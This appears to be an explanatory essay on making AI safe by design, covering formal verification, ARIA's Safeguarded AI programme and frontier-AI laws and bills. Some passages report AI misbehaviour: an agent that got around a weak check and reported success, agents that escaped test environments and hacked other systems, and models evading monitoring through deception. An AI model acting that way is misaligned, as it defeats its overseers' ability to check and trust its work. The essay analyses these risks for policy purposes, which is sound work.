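Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it won't crash, though such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Sceptics see this as a sign that strong guarantees about the physical world are a long way off. Engineers who use formal verification usually apply it to software. NASA's engineers used it on the program that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It protected against certain programming errors, but it could not show that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't break.

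The sceptics think that the most worrying dangers of AI are also the hardest to model. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what biologists could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model that predicts whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation would have to cover everyone who might read the answer. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about starting conditions, and collecting that data can be the most expensive part.

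Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, made a related criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024). Speaking only for himself, he said of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time directly on what could go wrong and why.

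He also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for its weights to be verified. Every network in the 2026 verification contest was much smaller. This objection matters less if the verifier checks an AI's proposals, as in the grid example, rather than its weights.

The advocates reply that a world model can be reliable without being exact. The engineers in the town knew only that demand would be between 80 and 100 megawatts, but their proof holds as long as the true value stays in that range. Because people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible human actions and that the verifier check the plan against all of them. This works if the set is small enough that some plan passes the check. The choices of thousands of customers on a grid tend to average out, but a single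 person's unusual reaction in a conversation may be what causes the harm.

Another reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit. A regulator could ask an independent engineer whether 100 megawatts is a reasonable maximum. The corresponding assumption is much harder to find for a chatbot that passed a set of tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could take control from people only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is less convincing, because such an AI would need only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across its weights in a form that no person could audit.

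### Guarantees for small tasks and short periods

Some advocates claim much less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. They think the approach suits tasks that scientists understand well, such as running power grids or supply chains, and don't expect to verify a chatbot. They would also verify a plan only for a limited period and watch for signs that the world no longer matches their model of it.

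The mathematics shows why the time limit matters. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a plan is safe for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is one in a thousand for each half hour, this gives a minimum of 95% for a day but only 24% for 30 days. The grid might still run well all month, but the proof gives little reason to expect that.

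Renewing the proof every morning wouldn't be enough, because 30 days at 95% each still come to 24% overall. Renewal helps if engineers use each day's data to correct the model, or if a monitor detects a mismatch early enough for the backup controller to take over. The proof also can't supply *ε*, so somebody has to estimate it from experience with the real grid, which is the kind of evidence the framework was supposed to improve on.

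The difficulty of proving a machine safe depends heavily on the guarantee chosen, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Two of the framework's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had earlier proposed DNA synthesis machines that could provably never make certain dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving each sequence safe for humans, and said it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders answered that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence was on an approved list. Engineers could plausibly build that, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list. A stricter check might reject any sequence that could help a virus enter a human cell. This would require much less knowledge of biology than predicting whether a sequence would cause illness, but it would also block some useful gene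 therapies.

Both sides therefore accept that proof works for closed tasks and don't expect it to work for open conversation. They disagree about how far it can extend beyond closed tasks, and whether extending it would make advanced AI safe. Critics complain that advocates cite closed tasks to show that the approach is feasible, but general-purpose AI to show why it is important. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace other safety work. Companies would still build general-purpose systems for the jobs that machine learning does best, and the risks of those systems would remain.

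The distinction between tasks is more useful to a regulator than the overall verdict. A rule that grid controllers must have a certificate could work, because a grid operator already has models of the grid and an agreed definition of failure. The same rule for general-purpose AI would forbid most of what people use it for.

### What changes when AI can write the proofs

Until recently, finding the proof was often the step that took the most work. Researchers had built a verified operating system kernel, C compiler and set of cryptographic protocols, but such projects took enormous expert effort. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would turn formal verification from a fringe pursuit into a normal part of software engineering.

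A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is a program that checks every step of a proof, which makes it possible to use proofs from an AI that nobody trusts. The part that does the checking, called the kernel, can be quite small. A proof may be very hard to find but easy to check, just as it takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 is right. An AI can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof, because the kernel will reject each one.

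By late 2026, AI was writing machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described one of the earlier cases in a May talk, *Lean* (2026). Two mathematicians resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000 and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

Software has seen similar progress. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write Coq proofs inside a program that accepted only complete proofs confirmed by Coq's kernel. It proved all 318 statements in one project. Earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. De Moura's March talk, also called *Lean* (2026), describes a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems that converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input.

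In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that verification stops being an extra burden once AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software. AI is still some way from this on larger projects. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues tested agents on 43 tasks based on real codebases with several connected parts, and found in August that the agents still fell short at that scale.

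Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people decide what to prove. For example, a natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet this specification without compressing anything.

Real projects run into subtler versions of the problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote and verified security software. One procedure for deriving cryptographic keys had two elements in the wrong order but passed every proof the researchers required. An encoder worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support. The researchers needed ordinary tests, trials with other people's software and human review of the specifications to catch such faults. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

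AI can also help find errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed errors that the benchmark's creators could then correct. A proof can reveal an impossible specification because the mistake is logical. But a specification that permits cutting off a town's electricity is logically sound, so only someone who knows what the grid is for would recognise the problem.

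AI may also make it possible to prove that a system stays safe indefinitely. Suppose a grid should run at 50 hertz, with a deviation of no more than 0.5. Each second, the controller halves the current deviation, and disturbances add at most 0.2. Starting from the largest permitted deviation, the next one is at most

0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.2 = 0.45

This is still within the limit, so the same reasoning applies to every later second, and a single inequality covers all future time. In a real grid with thousands of variables, nobody could find the right inequality by hand, but an AI might find one that a simple program could check. The result would still depend on someone's assumption that disturbances never exceed 0.2 hertz.

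### Britain's £59 million bet

The British government has paid for an attempt to build the whole design. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the framework paper's first author, directed it, and ARIA named Bengio the programme's scientific director.

Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. He organised the work around three reasons people gave for thinking this could not succeed.

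| Part of the programme | Claim it was meant to challenge | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts in a field write models and specifications without being mathematicians |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI would not be economically competitive | A controller with proven limits on risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
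| Applications | Nobody would use such systems even if they worked | An organisation running one in practice |

The programme was meant to produce a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, clinical trials or mobile networks. Dalrymple hoped that countries would then agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, which would be an international design rule. Using a simplified model, he calculated that such an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

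ARIA planned to award £18 million for the machine-learning part in a single grant to a non-profit organisation. In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), warned that it might fund none of the proposals. A second call in June, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set a deadline of 1 October for the full grant. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources, strong cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity, because the technology could be dangerous if misused.

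### How the plan changed

On 28 November 2025, about eight weeks after the deadline, the agency published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why it had abandoned the grant. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a quick decision. When Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that he would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple soon agreed, and so did the chief executive.

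His reason was that every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities the grant was supposed to pay for, so a specialised team would add much less than he had assumed when he designed the programme.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which it wanted to extend from physical systems to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. It then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems but let existing projects finish. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how the chains operate. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper with him, took over as director.

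In May 2026, Ammann's revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, added a political reason for the change. An international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that dangerous AI had been assumed to be something that might not become openly available, and that this assumption had failed. Gatekeepers would have reduced risk much more if people could reach the most powerful models only through them.

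The new priority is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. An earlier US military research programme had provided some evidence that this could work. Attackers repeatedly tried and failed to defeat verified software components on real systems, including a helicopter. But such components had required a great deal of human labour, which grew quickly with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this.

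By December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to apply at any time to build important security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams must state what kinds of attack they assume. They will work in eight-week cycles, after which a separate group will try to break what they have built.

The change brings the programme closer to tasks where proof already works. Programmers can specify what a firewall should do much more easily than what a city needs from its electricity supply, and they can find out within weeks whether an attacker can get through. Grids remain among the programme's later goals. Ammann concedes that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable "may not be tractable", and hopes that certificates like the frequency inequality will get around this. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several teams still working on the mathematics,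 including one at Oxford that aims to certify AI agents acting in the world.

### What ARIA got wrong, and how cheaply it could change its mind

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant before anyone had tried the work, so the programme never tested whether a provably safe controller could compete with an ordinary one. Its experience therefore doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. The programme's leaders understood the technology unusually well, but their forecasts of how fast AI would improve, who would have access to it and how willing countries would be to agree proved wrong in less than two years.

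The new forecast, that companies would supply the missing abilities anyway, has been partly right so far. General-purpose models became much better at finding proofs in 2026. But the cancelled grant also covered turning scientific knowledge into models that people could audit, reasoning reliably from those models, and training controllers that could fall back on a safe plan. Success with zlib is weak evidence that frontier models can do any of these. A commercial model also will not provide the secure, independent institution that ARIA had wanted to host the work.

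The mistake did relatively little damage because ARIA had divided the funding into stages and kept the right to award nothing. It had committed at most £1 million to the preparatory grants, and the £18 million was still available for something else. The applicants lost months of work, but no company had redesigned its products.

A regulator that had required gatekeepers in 2024 would have found it much harder to change course. Companies would have bought tools and trained staff to comply, and some would have had a commercial interest in keeping the rule. Amending it would probably have taken a consultation or a vote, rather than a conversation between a few managers. The rule would also have depended on the most dangerous models staying under their developers' control, and would have done little about models that anyone could download.

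Public funding can still give a regulator knowledge that would otherwise come too late. If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will show what a verified component costs, how long it takes to build and whether its stated assumptions hold under a determined attack. A government could then require proofs for a few kinds of critical software, with the specifications open to inspection, before deciding anything about AI in general. ARIA has not yet announced which teams it chose in the first round, so none of this evidence is available.

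## Laws and bills that avoid naming a design

ARIA could fund research into verified software without making anyone use it. Lawmakers can compel companies, but so far they have mostly avoided telling AI developers which architecture to choose. They specify which developers or models a law covers, which harms to prevent and who does the testing. US credit rules similarly allow lenders to use any model that lets them give accurate reasons for denying credit.

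### The EU AI Act

In 2021 the European Commission proposed defining AI by a list of techniques, such as machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no such list. It covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot and a drone controller could both fit this definition.

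Many of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring. Developers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and a way for a person to stop the system. These are design features, but a developer could add them to almost any architecture.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act's definition, which Wang and colleagues quote, covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. It mentions one training method, self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data. The words "including where" introduce this method as an example, so developers cannot avoid the Act by training a model another way.

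The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

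This model is just under the threshold. If it were trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would cross it, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, and its developer would have to evaluate it for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A customer who connected the model below the threshold to tools and ran it as an agent would not change the calculation.

The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can add a model that falls below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The power to add models helps with small but capable ones such as o1-mini, though the Commission must first notice that the model is dangerous.

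Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An early dispute is over whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has little say while a company is still deciding what to build, although it has strong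 powers over finished products.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

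| Proposal | Who would test models | What a developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | A model that meets safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |

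As Hashim and colleagues and the bills' sponsors describe them, none of the three requires or forbids an architecture. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to influencing how companies build models. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power could apply before training, when a company can still change its design, but it would restrict only how much the company used, not which design it chose.

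The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Its three sponsors, one a Republican, describe it as a minimum that states could exceed in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies could release several generations of models in that time.

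The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill was introduced on 23 July, only seven weeks after the draft. The July version based its requirements on the developer's size and would have created uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

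Even a law that leaves the design alone has much to settle, as the parent draft shows. It defines terms such as "catastrophic risk", "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", which are listed in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these definitions with the state laws in California and New York. The state laws treat a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as a safety incident, but the federal draft left this out. A regulator under the federal wording might therefore never learn of such deception, which is the behaviour that most worries many safety researchers.

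Lawmakers also disagree about who should decide what is safe enough. Most of the recent laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this approach. Each developer largely writes its own framework, so it can choose methods that suit its design. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute objected to letting companies set the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

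Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a separate bill that senators were negotiating at the time, which included a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The duty would not specify a design, so a court or regulator might later have to decide whether a company should have chosen a different architecture. Judges would then face the same shortage of evidence as the drafters, although they could also consider whatever had gone wrong.

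The AI Kill Switch Act, which is not one of the three bills, does require a particular technical feature. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company could comply with almost any architecture if it runs the model on its own servers. But it could not shut down copies of the weights that people have downloaded, so the requirement might restrict open release without mentioning it.

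### The case for leaving the design open

European rules on plant breeding show what can go wrong when a law names a technique. Under a 2001 EU directive, a breeder who uses recombinant DNA to insert a gene for herbicide tolerance needs a safety assessment and authorisation. A breeder who uses radiation to produce a plant with the same tolerance needs neither, because the directive exempts older forms of mutagenesis. Seed producers switched to mutagenesis because of this exemption.

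In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive's exemption did not cover newer methods of targeted mutagenesis. A breeder who made one precise change to a plant's DNA therefore faced stricter rules than one who caused many random changes.

The directive's drafters based the exemption on the safety record of the older methods, which breeders had used for decades. A regulator choosing between AI architectures has no comparable record for any of them.

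Wang and colleagues explain why lawmakers are tempted to use technical features anyway. People use the same general-purpose model to write children's stories, draft contracts and check computer code. These uses carry different risks and often share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and how much computation its training took. These properties are easy to measure but often only weakly related to the harm, so rules based on them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

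Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by regulating the developer. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product.

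This approach also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. A company might run dozens of small models together, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows how to make a biological weapon. A rule that applied to each model separately could miss all of these. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than changes in training methods, and it probably changes more slowly.

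The main weakness of a spending limit is that a smaller company could copy a dangerous method cheaply and stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the lighter burden on small companies as an advantage, and it is one as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. They leave open what the covered companies should have to do, so a regulator could know which companies to regulate and still not know whether to let them use latent reasoning.

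Even their sample wording mentions an architecture, defining the relevant research as work on advanced AI models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". A company developing something very different could argue that its spending did not count. Lawmakers can broaden the definition, but they still have to describe the technology, and they know only the kinds that already exist.

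### How a neutral rule can favour existing designs

A law can also assume a particular design without naming it. New Mexico's bill HB 60 defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. Wang and colleagues note that this requirement makes sense only for task-specific models. A lender can list the factors in a scorecard, but a chatbot's developer has no such list.

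Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give another example. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms respond to illegal content that one user provides and another requests. Many platforms now have AI tools that produce posts together with the user. Some scholars argue that the Act does not cover these posts, because its drafters assumed that people would supply the content.

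Safety tests can rest on similar assumptions. Suppose a regulator requires every developer to show that a monitor can catch sabotage by reading a model's reasoning and actions. Developers of language models already have tests for this. LawZero's Predictor outputs probabilities and takes no actions, so the monitor would have little to read. LawZero would have to pay for new tests and persuade the regulator to accept them. It would also get no credit for training the Predictor without rewards for consequences, because the test does not measure that. The rule's text treats every design alike, but continuing to build the kind of model the tests were made for would be cheaper.

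Timing also limits what a neutral rule can achieve. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company used a model internally, which is earlier than most laws. But the company would already have trained the model, which is one reason some people want limits on latent reasoning that apply before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose basing a law's coverage on technical features, agree that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training and that users can do little about them afterwards.

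Reed and colleagues, whose research received funding from Microsoft, reach a similar conclusion about agents. They begin with data protection law, which in theory holds an organisation responsible for a result however its software works. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this defence.

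Holding an organisation liable for whatever its agent does may not solve the problem, because in practice regulators usually ask whether the organisation identified the risks and took sensible precautions. Reed and colleagues argue that agents make this difficult. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the bank knows how it will use the model, but neither has both pieces of information. An agent can also choose steps that nobody expected, and it may learn to get around monitoring, so reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. The organisation must restrict what the agent can do "through technical means".

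Their legal support for this is fairly thin. The two data protection cases they cite involved a chatbot and a system for profiling employees, and neither tested how much freedom an agent may have. The practical argument is stronger. If a bank's agent pays suppliers, and the payment system rejects any transfer above £1,000 or to an account not on an approved list, an inspector can attempt forbidden transfers and see whether they fail. The agent could still split a £5,000 payment into five, so the bank would also need a daily limit.

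A rule requiring such limits would be a design rule, because it concerns the software around the model. But the regulator would not need to know which kind of network is safest, and the bank could add the limits after training. The limits would not work for an agent that caused harm through what it told people, since no payment system checks advice. They also could not make a model's reasoning readable. Naming a feature in law is therefore easier to justify for permissions than for the network itself.

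### Outcome rules need knowledge too

If a law leaves the design to developers, regulators instead need to know how to test whether a model is safe. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that these tests often use multiple-choice questions unlike the tasks people use the model for.

In comments on a blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for government assessment before release would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It suggests that, because there are about five frontier companies, the government might test models faster and more independently than a private testing industry, which does not exist yet.

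Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. He wants verifiers to compete and to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". This could work for frequent harms, because a careless verifier would soon have a worse record than its rivals. But if a catastrophe has never happened, careless and careful verifiers would have the same clean record on it, and the careless ones would probably charge less.

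An outside review of one company's safety case shows how hard this judgement can be, even for specialists. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

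METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who relied on published reports would not have seen those examples.

A reassuring result means much less if the test often misses problems. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test never raises a false alarm. If it detects 95% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to

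(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

If it detects only half of them, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the detection rate for real misalignment. METR could still rely on the limits of the models' abilities, but that argument weakens as models become more capable. A regulator who had approved Anthropic's July models on these grounds would need a different reason to approve their successors.

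The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would raise a related measurement problem. METR's time horizons are one possible measure, but the estimates have a wide margin of error. If CAISI allowed a company to double its models' time horizon between releases, that error could hide a violation or make a compliant company appear to have broken the rule.

Outcome rules can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to models with known dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. Reed and colleagues see the same incentive not to monitor, because a company that watches its system closely creates evidence that it knew about a problem. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could look for dangers themselves, but under the FRONTIER Act, finding them would depend largely on what the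 independent verifiers could demand to see.

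## When uncertain knowledge is enough to justify a design rule

Regulators will rarely be certain that one AI design is safer than another, and leaving the choice to companies can also turn out badly. A regulator therefore needs to know how likely a safety claim must be before a rule based on it does more good than harm. This depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the favoured design is safer
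- *B*, the harm that the rule avoids if the design is safer
- *H*, the extra harm that the rule causes if it is not, for example because companies give up a design that was better
- *C*, the cost of the rule in either case, such as slower products and compliance work

The expected value of the rule is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *C*

which is positive when

*p* > (*H* + *C*) ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose *B* is 100, *H* is 40 and *C* is 20. These numbers and the variations that follow are invented. The threshold is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43, so the rule is worthwhile even if the chance that the design is safer is slightly below half. A mistake does less damage if the government can easily reverse the rule. If that reduces *H* to 10, the threshold falls to 30 ÷ 110, or 0.27.

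The regulator only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. Experts whose estimates range from 0.5 to 0.9 should all support the rule at this threshold. If *C* is larger than *B*, the threshold is above 1 and even certainty would not justify the rule. A rule requiring weight-sparse models, which need at least 100 times the usual computing power, would be unjustified for this reason unless it prevented enormous harm.

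A lower limit can be enough for other unknowns too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives one for the productivity of safety research. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI below about 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. In his scenario, the most capable model's risk would be 57 times the limit without new safety knowledge. Researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times, which would take about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes if they used all of a company's computing power. Development can last at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The company also needs computing power to build the model, so a workable plan requires somewhat higher productivity. The figures come from forecasters' judgements, since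 nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

### When waiting is better

A regulator can also wait for evidence. If *p* is 0.5, adopting the rule now is worth 50 − 20 − 20 = 10. Suppose that a test available in a year will correctly identify the safer design 80% of the time. There is an even chance that the result will support the design the rule requires, which would raise *p* to 0.8 and make the rule worth 80 − 8 − 20 = 52. Otherwise *p* falls to 0.2, and the regulator does not adopt the rule and so gains and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of 52, or 26.

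Waiting is risky because companies may commit themselves to another design before the result arrives. The rule would then come too late, and waiting would be worth nothing. If the chance of this lock-in is *L*, waiting is worth 26 × (1 − *L*), which is more than 10 as long as *L* is below about 62%.

Economists call the gain from delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing it destroys species that nobody has studied, whereas waiting leaves both choices open. But delay gains nothing if no new information will resolve the uncertainty. In the example above, a test that was right only 55% of the time would not help, because even an unfavourable result would leave *p* at 0.45, and the regulator would still adopt the rule.

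The example also leaves out harm during the wait, which the OECD chapter discusses for global warming. If a fifth of the avoidable harm happens before the test result arrives, *B* falls to 80 for a later rule. Waiting is then worth 18 and is better than acting now only if the chance of lock-in is below 44%.

Rules can also be hard to undo. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that lasting environmental damage is a reason for stricter policy, while sunk costs and inflexible politics are a reason for weaker policy. In environmental economics, sunk costs and politics often have the larger effect. That may not hold for AI, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them.

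Some evidence also arrives only if somebody builds the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which may irreversibly spread something dangerous. They recommend that the regulator cap how fast a company can scale up a technology and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows and however little it cares about harm to others. The cap doesn't specify a design, but to set it the regulator needs its own estimate of the technology's benefits and harms, and it must be able to measure the technology's scale.

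### Estimating *p* when experts disagree

Counting experts is a poor way to estimate *p*, because many of them rely on the same evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group whose errors are correlated is worth a smaller number of independent experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for *J* experts with the same correlation *ρ* between each pair:

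equivalent number of independent experts = *J* ÷ (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation *ρ* between experts' errors is 0.5, 100 experts provide as much information as 1.98 independent ones, and no number of experts provides more than two independent ones would. Researchers who study AI designs read the same papers and often test the same few models. An open letter with 100 signatures may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one with five, which is equivalent to 1.67 independent experts.

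Asking only for a probability also hides how much evidence an expert has. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is on each side of a claim. An expert might give a probability of 0.5 because there are good studies on both sides, or because there are hardly any studies. The formula gives a rule the same value today in both cases, but new research is much more likely to change the answer in the second.

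Experts may still disagree after long debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, although both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, but the answer to one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

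The two groups also wanted different evidence, with the sceptics moved most by demonstrations of dangerous abilities and the worried group caring more about progress in alignment research. A regulator who waits for a test that convinces everyone could therefore wait a very long time. The project concerned catastrophe in general and predates today's agents, so disputes about particular designs might be easier to settle.

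A theorem by Robert Aumann helps explain such stalemates. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes it as showing that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. Real people are not perfectly rational, but the two groups did start from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

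Disagreement about *B* may matter more than disagreement about *p*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that typical estimates of harm were similar but experts differed sharply on the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who sets *B* at 1,000 instead of 100 should support the rule if there is even a 6% chance that the design is safer.

A regulator might give more weight to the experts who know the subject best. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Ignorance may explain their lack of concern, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read safety research.

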